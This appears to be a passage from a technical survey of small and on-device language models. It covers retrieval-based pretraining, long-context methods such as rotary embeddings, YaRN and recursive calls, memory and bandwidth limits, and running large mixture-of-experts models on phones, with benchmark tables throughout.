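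These tests also provide little evidence about whether QueryLM can identify when a search is needed, because the researchers forced it to search at the start of every answer.

QueryLM had slightly weaker general abilities than the ordinary models. Before fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 to 2.5 points lower on eight tests of language understanding and common sense, taken without search. After fine-tuning, it scored between 2.2 points lower and half a point higher. The researchers also trained a 3.3-billion-parameter version that kept only the two most useful searches in each document. It matched the ordinary model on general abilities and kept part of QueryLM's advantage in answering questions, which suggests that QueryLM's losses came mainly from reading less original text.

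### Large models mark up the training text

To train each of these small models, researchers first had a much larger model mark up an initial set of documents. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o on 1,000 documents for LMLM, Feldman and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60,000 for Co-LMLM, and Ponkshe and colleagues used GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, on 10,000 for QueryLM. Using the large models for everything would have cost too much, so the teams trained smaller models to imitate the markup and ran those over the full collection.

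The large model therefore influences what the small one will memorise. Gemini was instructed not to mark anything an educated adult would know without looking it up, such as Paris being the capital of France, but to mark facts like the date of the Battle of Gettysburg. As a guide, it was to mark about as many facts as an encyclopedia article has links. This puts Karpathy's basic curriculum into practice, although nobody tested whether a different division between marked and unmarked facts would produce a better model.

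The smaller annotators made a fair number of mistakes. In a check of 790 of Co-LMLM's annotations, 76% were fully correct. The annotators found 97% of the facts they should have marked, but they also marked things that were not facts, and some of their questions revealed information from later in the document.

This makes a developer less dependent on a large model than distilling a whole model would, because the large model is needed only once, for a small sample. Feldman and colleagues also released their markup for Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of web text, which other developers can reuse without paying for a large model. A developer working in another language or with specialised documents would still need to produce new markup.

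### Adding lookups to an existing model

Developers can teach an existing model to use a database instead of pretraining a new one. KARLA does this with Qwen3 models from Alibaba. Crespin and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write about 37,000 paragraphs that included database lookups, based on facts in YAGO, a general-knowledge database. They then fine-tuned the Qwen models on these paragraphs, using the masked loss. They replaced the results of a tenth of the lookups with a failure message, so that the models would learn to answer from their weights when a lookup fails.

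On PopQA's questions about rare things, the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 78.6% and the 8-billion-parameter version 80.6%, so model size hardly matters when one lookup supplies the answer. The same base models scored 54.5% and 58.7% when given the relevant database entries in their context windows.

The test favoured KARLA because the researchers had replaced ambiguous names with unambiguous Wikipedia titles. The system also gave KARLA a short description of each entity. Without these descriptions, the small version scored 56.0%, little better than having the entries in context. On biographies, KARLA scored about the same as the simpler method at both sizes.

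*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds three kinds of memory to a language model without changing the original model. Two are neural networks trained to imitate the predictions of a retrieval system, which gives the model some of the benefit of retrieval without a search. A small router sets the weight of each network for every token. The third is a list of questions and answers that anyone can extend. If a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the system returns the stored answer.

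These additions raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on five sets of questions from 32.1% to 37.1%, compared with 33.4% when it read retrieved passages. The model produced its first token after 45 milliseconds, compared with 135 with ordinary retrieval. However, the list included questions and answers from the same benchmarks' training data. In a separate analysis, consulting the list raised scores by about 8 points on three of the tests, so some of the improvement may come from the list containing questions similar to those in the tests. A phone owner's questions would rarely match a prepared list so closely.

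### Whether the datastores fit on a device

Moving facts out of a model's weights helps on a phone only if the phone has room to store them elsewhere. The sizes below are rough estimates based on the number of entries in each datastore.

| Datastore | Contents | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeKG, a biomedical database also used with KARLA | 129,000 entities and 4 million facts | Under 1 gigabyte |
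| LMLM's database | 54.6 million facts | 5 gigabytes compressed, 84 uncompressed |
| YAGO | 49 million entities and 109 million facts | 5 gigabytes compressed, 75 uncompressed |
| Wikipedia text for QueryLM | 4 billion tokens | 16 gigabytes |
| Co-LMLM's index of Wikipedia | 240 million facts | 23 to 58 gigabytes |
| Co-LMLM's index of Wikipedia and web pages | 2.2 billion facts | 211 gigabytes |
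| Web pages for QueryLM | 134 million documents | 540 gigabytes |

The figures for Co-LMLM are the number of facts multiplied by the 96 or 240 bytes that the researchers used for each vector. For LMLM and YAGO, the larger figure is based on full-precision vectors of 1,536 bytes and the smaller one on vectors of 96 bytes. These figures exclude the text of the facts, which might add a few gigabytes to most of the indexes and tens of gigabytes to the largest. The two figures for QueryLM cover only the text, at 4 bytes per token and 4 kilobytes per web document, so a search index would add to them.

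A phone with 256 gigabytes of storage could hold any one of the first five. Co-LMLM's larger index would nearly fill the phone, but would fit on a laptop with a terabyte. Speed is also an obstacle. The researchers kept Co-LMLM's indexes in working memory, but even 23 gigabytes is more than a phone or most laptops have free, so such devices would have to read the index from storage, which is slower.

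The models can also be larger than their names suggest. QueryLM's parameter counts leave out some lookup tables that the model uses as it runs. With these tables included, the 1.4-billion-parameter version stores 2.6 billion parameters and the 3.3-billion-parameter version stores 5.5 billion.

Models also give worse answers with a datastore that fits on a device than with the whole web. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models with different sources, allowing one search per question. Each cell gives the ordinary model's score first and QueryLM's second. The 400-million-parameter models here are versions trained for about ten times as long.

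| Size | No search | Wikipedia | 134 million web documents | Tavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 13.8% / 8.9% | 16.6% / 21.7% | 17.4% / 24.5% | 25.4% / 30.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 17.7% / 8.1% | 25.1% / 25.5% | 27.6% / 27.9% | 33.6% / 35.4% |
| 3.3 billion | 15.4% / 5.0% | 28.4% / 27.5% | 30.6% / 30.3% | 36.8% / 36.9% |

With Wikipedia alone, the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM scored about 10 points lower than with Tavily. At that size and above, pretraining on searches made almost no difference when the models searched a local collection. It raised the smallest model's score by 5 to 7 points, so the method is most promising for devices that cannot run a larger model.

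QueryLM was also much worse than an ordinary model when it could not search at all. The 1.4-billion-parameter version answered 8.1% of the questions, less than half as many as the ordinary model.

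## How well small models use long inputs and retrieved text

QueryLM and similar systems read a few retrieved sentences at a time. Many people would want a local model to handle much more text, such as a contract, a year of email or a folder of medical notes. The model must then either read all of it or find the relevant parts, and both depend on how well it uses the text in its context window.

### How a model keeps track of position

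Attention compares a list of numbers computed from the current token, called its query, with the key of every earlier token. The better a key matches, the more that token influences the output. This comparison ignores word order, so most open-weight models add it with rotary position embeddings, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each plane turns at its own speed. Plane *i* contributes this much to the match:

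|*q*| × |*k*| × cos(φ + (*m* − *n*) × θᵢ), where θᵢ = *b*^(−2*i*/*d*)

- |*q*| and |*k*| are the lengths of the two arrows, and φ is the angle between them before any turning.
- *m* and *n* are the positions of the current and earlier tokens, so only the distance between them matters.
- θᵢ is how far plane *i* turns per token. It depends on *d*, the number of numbers in each key, and on *b*, a constant called the base.

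xGen-small, a pair of models from Salesforce with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, makes a good example. According to Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, it began with a window of 4,096 tokens, a base of 10,000 and 128 numbers per key, which gives 64 planes. The fastest plane turns 57.3° per token. The slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to go round once, so within 4,096 tokens it turns only 27°.

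This is why a model fails beyond its training length. At a distance of 131,072 tokens, the slowest plane would have turned 867°, but the model was trained only on angles up to 27° for that plane. The fast planes are less of a problem because they go through every angle many times in a short text. But 18 of the 64 planes never complete a full turn in 4,096 tokens, and at longer distances they can produce very wrong matches.

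### Stretching the window

In 2023, Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta proposed position interpolation, which squeezes the new positions into the old range. To make xGen-small's original window 32 times longer, a developer would divide every position by 32. Token 131,072 would then get the angles token 4,096 had before, which the model saw in training. But neighbouring tokens become hard to tell apart, because the fastest plane now turns only 1.8° between them.

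YaRN, which Bowen Peng and colleagues released later that year, avoids this by treating the planes differently. It counts how many turns, *r*, each plane makes within the original window, and replaces θᵢ with

(1 − γ) × θᵢ / *s* + γ × θᵢ

Here *s* is how many times longer the new window is. With the usual settings, γ is 0 for planes that make less than one turn, 1 for planes that make more than 32, and (*r* − 1)/31 for those in between. In this example, 21 planes keep their speed, 18 slow down by the full factor of 32, and the other 25 slow down by less.

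| Plane | Original turn per token | Position interpolation | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 57.3° | 1.8° | 57.3° |
| Middle | 0.57° | 0.018° | 0.12° |
| Slowest | 0.0066° | 0.0002° | 0.0002° |

YaRN also sharpens attention slightly, because a longer text spreads attention over more tokens. Nijkamp and colleagues note that the Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, use YaRN to handle up to 128,000.

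Salesforce used a third method for xGen-small, raising the base of the rotary position encoding first to 8 million and then to 128 million. A higher base doesn't change the rotation speed of the fastest plane, but it slows all the others, and it slows the slowest planes by the largest factor.

### What training on long texts adds

Rescaling gives the model angles it can use, but the model still has to learn to connect a clause on page 2 with an exception on page 90, so developers continue training it on long texts. Salesforce trained xGen-small first on sequences of 32,768 tokens and then on sequences of 131,072. It included some sequences of up to about 256,000 tokens so that 128,000 would not be at the limit of the training lengths. Developers often pack several documents into one long sequence, and Salesforce also stopped the model from attending across document boundaries.

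Nijkamp and colleagues compared xGen-small with other base models on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks such as finding planted facts, tracking variables and picking out the most frequent words. The scores below are averages over input lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model family | Version with 3–4 billion parameters | Version with 7–9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 79.0 | 86.1 |
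| xGen-small | 76.4 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 75.8 | 82.4 |

In each family, the larger version averaged about 7 to 10 points higher. When inputs grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters lost more than 10 points, while the larger xGen-small lost about 2. Long training seems to have helped there, although the smaller xGen-small still scored below a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

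Training on longer texts can also make a model worse. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that a longer training window improved models only up to an intermediate length. Performance tended to level off or fall once the window was 15 to 32 times as long as the test texts, and models also got worse at questions they answered from their weights. Developers who want a small model to do well on short tasks therefore have a reason to limit its training window.

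### Extending a finished model

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) extends the context of two existing models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, without changing their weights. Oskin measured how the models attend to distant text and found that beyond a few thousand tokens, only the slowly rotating planes of their position encoding matter. The models match a distant token by its content and rough location, so software can move the token's attention key to a different position and the models will still attend to it.

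The system keeps the last 8,192 tokens in place. It stores the keys and values of all earlier text in the computer's ordinary memory, with an index of the unusual words in each sentence. When the user asks a question, the system looks up the question's unusual words and loads the matching sentences into 16,384 slots just behind the recent text. If the model writes another unusual word while answering, the system also loads the sentences for that word, then processes the question again from the start.

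The models found a planted seven-digit code at least 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, the extended Llama model scored 70.8, compared with 69.9 when it processed the full text in the normal way and 14.8 when it processed only the recent text. It also generated text about 1.65 times as fast as when it processed the full text. At 32,000 tokens, Mistral scored 67.8 with the new system and 75.5 without it, and its accuracy on questions that combine two facts was 66% instead of 91%.

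This is a form of retrieval inside the model, and it has the same weakness as keyword search. Suppose a long contract says that Ms Okafor keeps the warehouse keys. The model will find that sentence when asked about Okafor by name, but may miss it when asked who can unlock the storage building. Ordinary attention has the same weakness. Oskin found that models could match a description to a passage 95% of the time near the front of the window, but only 0% to 16% of the time at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model tested had this problem, including one with 70 billion parameters, so a somewhat larger model would not solve it. Storing the attention keys and values for a million tokens also takes far more memory than a phone has.

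### Advertised and usable length

A model may accept a long text without being able to use it well. *LongBench Pro* (2026) tested GLM-4.6, a large model with an advertised window of 198,000 tokens. When the researchers let it read up to 190,000 tokens, its outputs became unstable and its scores fell sharply.

The length of input a model can use depends on the task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) showed this by sorting tasks by how much of the text the answer depends on. In a list of 1,000 lines, the answer depends on only one line if the task is to find a planted sentence, but on all 1,000 if the task is to count the lines about sport. Finding every pair of lines that meets some condition could take 499,500 comparisons.

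GPT-5 has a context window of 272,000 tokens and finds planted sentences reliably. On OOLONG, a test that requires labelling almost every line and combining the labels, it scored 44% at 131,000 tokens. On a version that requires comparing pairs, it scored 0.1% at 32,000 tokens. High scores on finding planted sentences, which developers often use to advertise long windows, are therefore weak evidence that a model can draw a conclusion from a whole document.

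*CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn something new from a text and apply it, found a similar decline. Most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks when the text was under 4,000 tokens and 5% to 10% when it was over 32,000. More reasoning helped many models with the longer texts but did not stop the decline.

Small models may stop benefiting from longer inputs sooner than large ones. *MHRC-Bench* (2026) tested models on completing code that describes computer hardware. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 mostly kept improving with up to 8,192 tokens of surrounding code, while four smaller fine-tuned models did best with 2,048. One of these, a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters, completed 26% to 38% of examples exactly right with 2,048 tokens, depending on the kind of code, and 20% to 30% with 4,096. But on a measure that gives credit for nearly correct code, its score rose slightly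 for three of the four kinds. The extra text seems to have made small mistakes more common without making the output completely wrong.

### Reading everything or a few passages

A model that struggles to read a whole document can search it and read only the relevant parts. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They saved each long input as a file and let the model search it with ordinary command-line tools, so only the matching excerpts entered its context window. When the window approached a limit of roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model wrote a short summary of its progress and plans, then continued from that summary in an empty window.

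Across seven sets of long-document tasks, Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than when it read the whole input. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 points higher. Some inputs were longer than Opus 4.5's context window, which probably explains part of its largest gains. Opus 4.5 read roughly the same amount of text as documents got longer, because most questions needed only a small part of each document.

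This supports one part of the case for small models, since a short context window and a good search tool may be enough for most questions about long documents, without the trillion tokens of context that Altman imagined for a tiny model. However, the model has to choose the search terms, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can draw on a lot of knowledge about what a document is likely to contain. Belcak and colleagues did not test any model under 10 billion parameters.

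One study tested five open-weight models on long programming tasks, where the model's own work fills up its context window. The smallest, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, fixed 68.6% of software problems with no limit on its window and 65.0% with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Another Qwen model, with 80 billion parameters of which 3 billion run for each token, fell from 53.0% with no limit to 3.6% with 16,000 tokens, but scored 49.2% with 48,000. At the shortest limit, it wrote so much at each step that it had little room to make progress before it had to summarise and start again. So a short window can work on a local device, but some models need training to use it efficiently.

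### Whether small models use the right passage

Even when search finds the right passage, the model has to take the answer from it. Pandey (2026) reports in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* that small models are very bad at this. Pandey gave four models 756 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and looked separately at the questions each model had got wrong without the passage and those it had got right.

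| Model | Correct with the passage, if wrong without it | Still correct with the passage, if right without it |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 0% | 0% (very few questions) |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 10.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 12.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14.6% | 58.4% |

These figures are probably too pessimistic. If they were typical, looking facts up would be almost useless for a small model, but the scoring counted an answer only if it matched the expected words exactly. A model that gave the right date for the Eiffel Tower in a full sentence got no credit. With looser scoring, the 7-billion-parameter model's 14.6% rises to about 21%.

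A bigger problem is that many of the passages probably mentioned the answer without supporting it. For example, an article about a football match might mention Denmark without saying which country Jutland is in. Pandey drew the passages from a random 2% of English Wikipedia and treated a passage as correct if it contained the answer's words. A sample that small would usually not include the article a question is about, yet 76% of the questions had a matching passage. Pandey acknowledges that passages could match without supporting the answer, and found that removing the 15% that looked least relevant made almost no difference. But removing 15% would not fix the problem if most of the passages did not support the answer. About a quarter of the largest model's errors were refusals to answer from the passage, and some of those may have been the right response.

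Other tests of similar models gave much better results. Feldman and colleagues doubled the trivia score of a SmolLM2 model, the same size as the one that scored 0% here, by giving it Wikipedia passages.

*Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) used conditions closer to how people would run a local model. It tested 17 models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions, using passages from Russian documents on a variety of subjects. All the models ran on an ordinary processor with their weights quantized to about 4 or 5 bits. AI judges, which can make mistakes, gave the best model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, 0.72 out of 1 for correctness. That was close to the score of OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 mini, which is far from the strongest hosted model. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.71 and answered considerably faster. On faithfulness, which measures whether an answer sticks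 to the passages, the two Qwen3 models scored 0.83 and 0.80.

Passages can also mislead a model that already knows the answer. In Pandey's test, the 7-billion-parameter model kept 58% of its correct answers when the passage contained the answer, but only 49% when an ordinary search chose the passages. The gap was slightly smaller, and not statistically significant, for the other two Qwen models. Singh and colleagues found that larger models were better at turning retrieved passages into correct choices. Pandey suggests searching only when the model probably lacks the answer, though that requires a reliable way to tell.

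Another option is to add facts to a finished model instead of retrieving them. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, wrote new facts into quantized models by adjusting each weight within its rounding error. Without retrieved passages, the altered models answered 78% to 88% of the PopQA questions about rare things that the original models could not answer. But after five more batches of facts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model kept only 19% of what it had recalled from the first batch. It kept 85% when each round of training repeated some of the older material. The method therefore seems better suited to a small, stable set of facts than to a large collection that keeps changing.

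### Splitting a long input into many short calls

Search does not help much when the answer depends on every line. Zhang and colleagues designed recursive language models for such cases. The system stores the input in a programming environment and gives the model only its length and opening. The model then writes code to inspect the text, split it and call a language model on the pieces, so no single call needs a long context window. For example, to find the most common complaint in 5,000 customer comments, it could write a loop that has a language model label 20 comments at a time, and then count the labels with ordinary code.

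The tests used GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls, and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters. All scores are percentages.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5, recursive | Qwen3-Coder alone | Qwen3-Coder, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a collection of code | 24.0 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| Questions that combine facts from 1,000 documents | 0 | 91.3 | 0 | 44.7 |
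| Labelling and combining every line | 44.0 | 56.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Comparing pairs of lines | 0.1 | 58.0 | 0.1 | 23.1 |

In the first two tasks, the text was often too long for a model to read on its own. Both models improved greatly, but GPT-5 improved far more on two of the four tasks. The method works better with models that are good at programming and breaking up problems, and Qwen3-Coder made many more coding errors than GPT-5.

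Recursive calls do not always help. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, found that GPT-5 did better on two of three tasks when it could write code to search the text but could not call another model. They also had a model write eight programs and chose one based on how far the answers agreed, how confident the model was and how short its reasoning was. This improved results more, and raised Qwen3-Coder's score on the 1,000-document task from 37% to 60%. They found that recursion often made results worse when the text already fitted in the context window. Letting the calls make further calls is even riskier. It helped GPT-5 compare pairs of lines, but *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) found that it severely reduced the performance of two large open-weight models, which made redundant calls and failed to keep to the required format.

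Small models need training before they can use the method. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and a window of about 32,000 tokens, struggled at first because it did not program well enough. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 1,000 examples of Qwen3-Coder doing the same kind of work, which took 48 hours on one data-centre chip. Its scores rose by a median of 28% across the four tasks, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on texts of up to 64,000 tokens, and it improved on texts of up to a million tokens as well. A small team could afford this training, although Qwen3-8B again depended on a much larger model for its examples.

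An alternative is to train a model to reason over long texts directly. *π²* (2026) trained models this way, including one with 4 billion parameters. On OOLONG, the recursive method scored 41.6 and the specially trained model scored 33.3, though the comparison was not strict. Combining the two methods improved some results and worsened others, so developers cannot assume that the gains add together.

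The trained 8-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-5 on three tasks when GPT-5 worked without the recursive method. GPT-5 alone scored 44% or less on all four tasks in the table, but with the recursive method it scored from 56% to 91%. Splitting up the input therefore lets a small model do work that the largest models once could not, but a large model using the same method still does better.

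## What phones and personal computers can run

Whether a phone or laptop can run a model depends mainly on its working memory, or RAM, which the model shares with the operating system and other apps. The model's weights and KV cache both take up RAM, and the processor has to read them again for every token it generates. Flash storage, where a phone keeps its photos and apps, holds far more but is much slower. Developers therefore usually make the whole model small enough to fit in RAM.

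### How much memory a model takes

The weights take up this many bytes:

parameters × bits per weight / 8

A model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each therefore needs 2 GB.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | 0.25 GB |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 6.8 GB |
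| 177 billion | 354 GB | 88.5 GB | 44 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger, because quantized weights also need scaling factors and developers often keep some weights at higher precision. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), from the model-compression company PrismML, reports that a good 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 18 GB. PrismML has compressed the same model much further. One version allows each weight only three values (−1, 0 and +1) and takes up 5.9 GB. Another allows only two values and takes up 3.9 GB, which fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. PrismML recommends the 5.9 GB version for quality.

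The KV cache needs this many bytes for each token in the context window:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

- The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value.
- Each layer of the network stores its own keys and values.
- Attention makes several comparisons side by side, and each set of keys and values it uses is a key-value head.
- The head width is how many numbers each key or value contains.

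Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 147,456 bytes to the key-value cache. The cache becomes larger than 2 GB of weights after about 13,600 tokens, or roughly 10,000 words. At 131,072 tokens it takes up 19.3 GB, which is nearly ten times the size of the weights and more than the total memory of most phones.

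### How fast it can generate text

To generate one token, the processor has to read almost all of an ordinary model's weights and the whole cache. It does very little arithmetic with each number it reads, so it usually spends most of its time waiting for memory. This sets a limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes the processor can read each second. Suppose a phone can read 60 GB per second and runs Qwen3-4B with 4-bit weights:

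| Tokens in context | KV cache | Read for each new token | Fastest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Almost nothing | 2 GB | 30 tokens per second |
| 8,192 | 1.2 GB | 3.2 GB | 19 |
| 32,768 | 4.8 GB | 6.8 GB | 9 |
| 131,072 | 19.3 GB | 21.3 GB | 2.8 |

The first speed is much faster than people read, and the last is slower. Quantizing the weights further would speed up generation with short contexts but would barely help with long ones. At 131,072 tokens, cutting the weights from 2 GB to 1 GB would make the model only about 5% faster. Lu and colleagues also found that quantization helped less as contexts grew, and that speed depends on a model's design as well as its size. In one pair they tested, the model with 25% more parameters produced its first token 32% faster.

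When a model reads a prompt, it can process many tokens together and use each weight for all of them, so its reading speed is usually limited by how fast the processor can do arithmetic. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, plus attention to every token before it. At an assumed 5 trillion operations per second, Qwen3-4B would take about 17 seconds to read 8,192 tokens and 20 minutes to read 131,072. The longer text has 16 times as many tokens but takes about 70 times as long, because each token has more earlier tokens to attend to.

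### Shrinking the cache

Two of the four main ways to reduce the memory a long context needs are sharing key-value heads and quantizing the cache. In Qwen3-4B, 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads, so the cache is a quarter of the size it would be if each query head had its own keys and values. Cache quantization stores the keys and values at lower precision, as ordinary quantization does with the weights.

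Recurrent layers keep a summary of fixed size, which they update as each token arrives, instead of separate keys and values for every token, so they can lose details. Sparse attention keeps all the keys and values but reads only those that a compact index picks as most likely to be relevant. This saves reading time but not storage, and it can miss a passage that the index ranks too low.

The next table applies these methods one after another to a model shaped like Qwen3-4B, with 131,072 tokens of context and the same 60 GB per second. The last three rows use the formats and proportions of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a much larger Alibaba model that Krause (2026), in *Millie 2*, adapted to run on phones.

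| Design | Cache stored | Cache read for each new token | Fastest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared heads | 77 GB | 77 GB | 0.8 tokens per second |
| Shared heads | 19.3 GB | 19.3 GB | 2.8 |
| And an 8-bit cache | 10.3 GB | 10.3 GB | 4.9 |
| And recurrent layers in place of three-quarters of the layers | 2.6 GB | 2.6 GB | 13 |
| And sparse attention in the rest | 2.6 GB | 0.08 GB | 29 |

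With all four techniques, the long context barely slows the model down. But only cache quantization is easy to add to a finished model. The others change how the network works, so developers normally have to build them in during training. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses shared heads, recurrent layers and sparse attention. Its 16-bit cache uses one-sixth as much memory per token as Qwen3-4B's, although the model has 44 times as many parameters.

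### Long contexts on a single graphics card

A desktop computer with a good graphics card has much more bandwidth than a phone. Dürrmeier and Lerner (2026), in *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts*, tested whether one user benefits from it. They used three generations of Nvidia workstation cards:

| Card | Memory | Bandwidth | Limit for Qwen3-4B with 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 24 GB | 672 GB per second | 32 tokens per second |
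| RTX 6000 Ada | 48 GB | 960 GB per second | 45 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 96 GB | 1,792 GB per second | 84 |

The last column shows the bandwidth formula's results for 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache. To see how close software comes to such limits, Dürrmeier and Lerner timed one layer of each model. A model's layers have the same structure, so they could study contexts of up to a million tokens this way even when the full model would not have fitted on the card.

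Attention took up most of the time at long contexts. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, it accounted for half of the time at 8,000 tokens and more than 90% at several hundred thousand. Newer cards did little to reduce this time. The rest of the layer ran up to three times as fast on the newest card as on the oldest. But at the longest contexts, attention in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models was only about 12% faster on the Blackwell card than on the Ada card, even though the Blackwell card has nearly twice the bandwidth.

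The software was the main problem. With a single user and few attention heads, it did not split attention into enough pieces to keep the card busy. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it used only 21% of the Blackwell card's bandwidth. A known fix, Flash-Decoding, processes segments of the cache at the same time, but Dürrmeier and Lerner found that the standard compiler did not choose it automatically. They tested code from PyTorch, a general-purpose toolkit, so programs written for local use may do better.

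They also suggest keeping most of the cache outside the card and loading each layer's share just before the card needs it. By their measurements, the newest card could do this with little delay because it has enough spare bandwidth during attention and the steps that prepare for it. But current hardware doesn't let the card start the transfer at the right moment, and faster attention would leave less time for the transfer. If the method worked, it would allow longer contexts without compressing the model. This could matter for factual recall, since even 8-bit quantization reduced performance on knowledge-heavy tasks by 8 to 10% in earlier research they cite.

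### Leaving most of the model in flash storage

Phones can use the same idea for the weights. Apple has built a 20-billion-parameter model that stays in flash storage, while RAM holds only the 1 billion to 4 billion parameters in use. Its design derives from mixture-of-experts, which divides parts of a model into sub-networks called experts. Apple considers flash too slow for swapping experts at every token, so the model selects a set for each prompt and changes it only occasionally. Apple's experimental memory bank similarly loaded blocks once per question. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists the model for release in autumn 2026 on Macs and the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air.

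Krause's system, Millie 2, does swap experts for every token. It was released in November 2026 and runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 177 billion parameters, on an iPhone 18 Pro with 12 GB of RAM. Sohail's *iPhone 17 Pro Successfully Demonstrated Running A 400B Large Language Model* had already described a video of a larger model running on a phone, although Krause calls Qwen3.8-Flash-Next about five times as large as models that people had previously run on phones. Millie 2 is the more important result because Krause measured its speed and quality in detail.

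The method works because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses only about 6.7 billion parameters for each token. Each of its 48 layers has 512 experts to choose from and runs ten of them, plus one that it always runs. Another 51 billion parameters are in tables that the model looks up by pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, and each token needs only a few rows. Millie 2 keeps 32 experts per layer in RAM and the other 480 in flash. For each token, it then does the following:

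1. While one layer is still computing, a small predictor scores the experts that the next layer is likely to want.
2. The system adds a bonus of 1.5 to the scores of experts already in RAM, and to the best-scoring expert that is not.
3. It nominates the ten experts with the highest scores and starts loading any that are missing.
4. When the next layer is ready, it picks the best ten experts from those now in RAM, using up-to-date scores and no bonus.

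With the bonus, the model sometimes uses a slightly less suitable expert to avoid waiting for a better one to load. In Krause's test, the bonus cut the average number of experts loaded per layer for each token from 5.1 to 1.45. An expert takes up about 1.9 MB, so the phone reads roughly 130 MB from flash for each token instead of 460 MB.

Millie 2 treats long contexts in a similar way. It keeps an index of the whole text in RAM, with one entry for every four tokens, and leaves most of the keys and values in flash. Each attention layer uses the index to choose up to 2,048 earlier tokens to read, again favouring those already in RAM. These are the savings at a million tokens:

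| | 16-bit, all in RAM | Compressed, all in RAM | Millie 2's share in RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 354 GB | 56.1 GB | 5.5 GB |
| Keys and values | 24.6 GB | 13.1 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Index | 0.8 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Total | 379 GB | 69.5 GB | 6.1 GB |

The main version stores most expert weights in 3 bits and averages 2.5 bits across the whole model. Compression this heavy normally damages a model, so Krause trained the compressed model to imitate the original's predictions. The training used about 39 million tokens and adjusted only the scaling factors, one for every 128 expert weights. It applied the same restrictions on experts as the phone does, so the model could learn to compensate for them.

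### How good the phone version is

Krause compared the original model with the main version and with a smaller one whose expert weights can take only three values. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Original | Main version (56.3 GB) | Smaller version (36.9 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 90.4 | 91.9 | 84.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 91.2 | 90.5 | 83.3 |
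| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 78.8 | 76.6 | 73.8 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 82.0 | 81.0 | 73.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 80.6 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 73.0 | 68.5 | 53.9 |

The main version stays within five points of the original on all six benchmarks. It scores slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, by three questions out of 198. The smaller version loses much more, especially on command-line tasks.

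Most of these tests ran on data-centre chips that imitated the phone's restrictions. Krause had the phone and the chips predict the same text to check the imitation, and their predictions were very similar. Two other tests ran on real phones. The main version completed 45 of 70 web browser tasks on an iPhone, while the original completed 43 on a server. The smaller version completed 69% of 116 tasks in Android apps on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, compared with 76% for the original.

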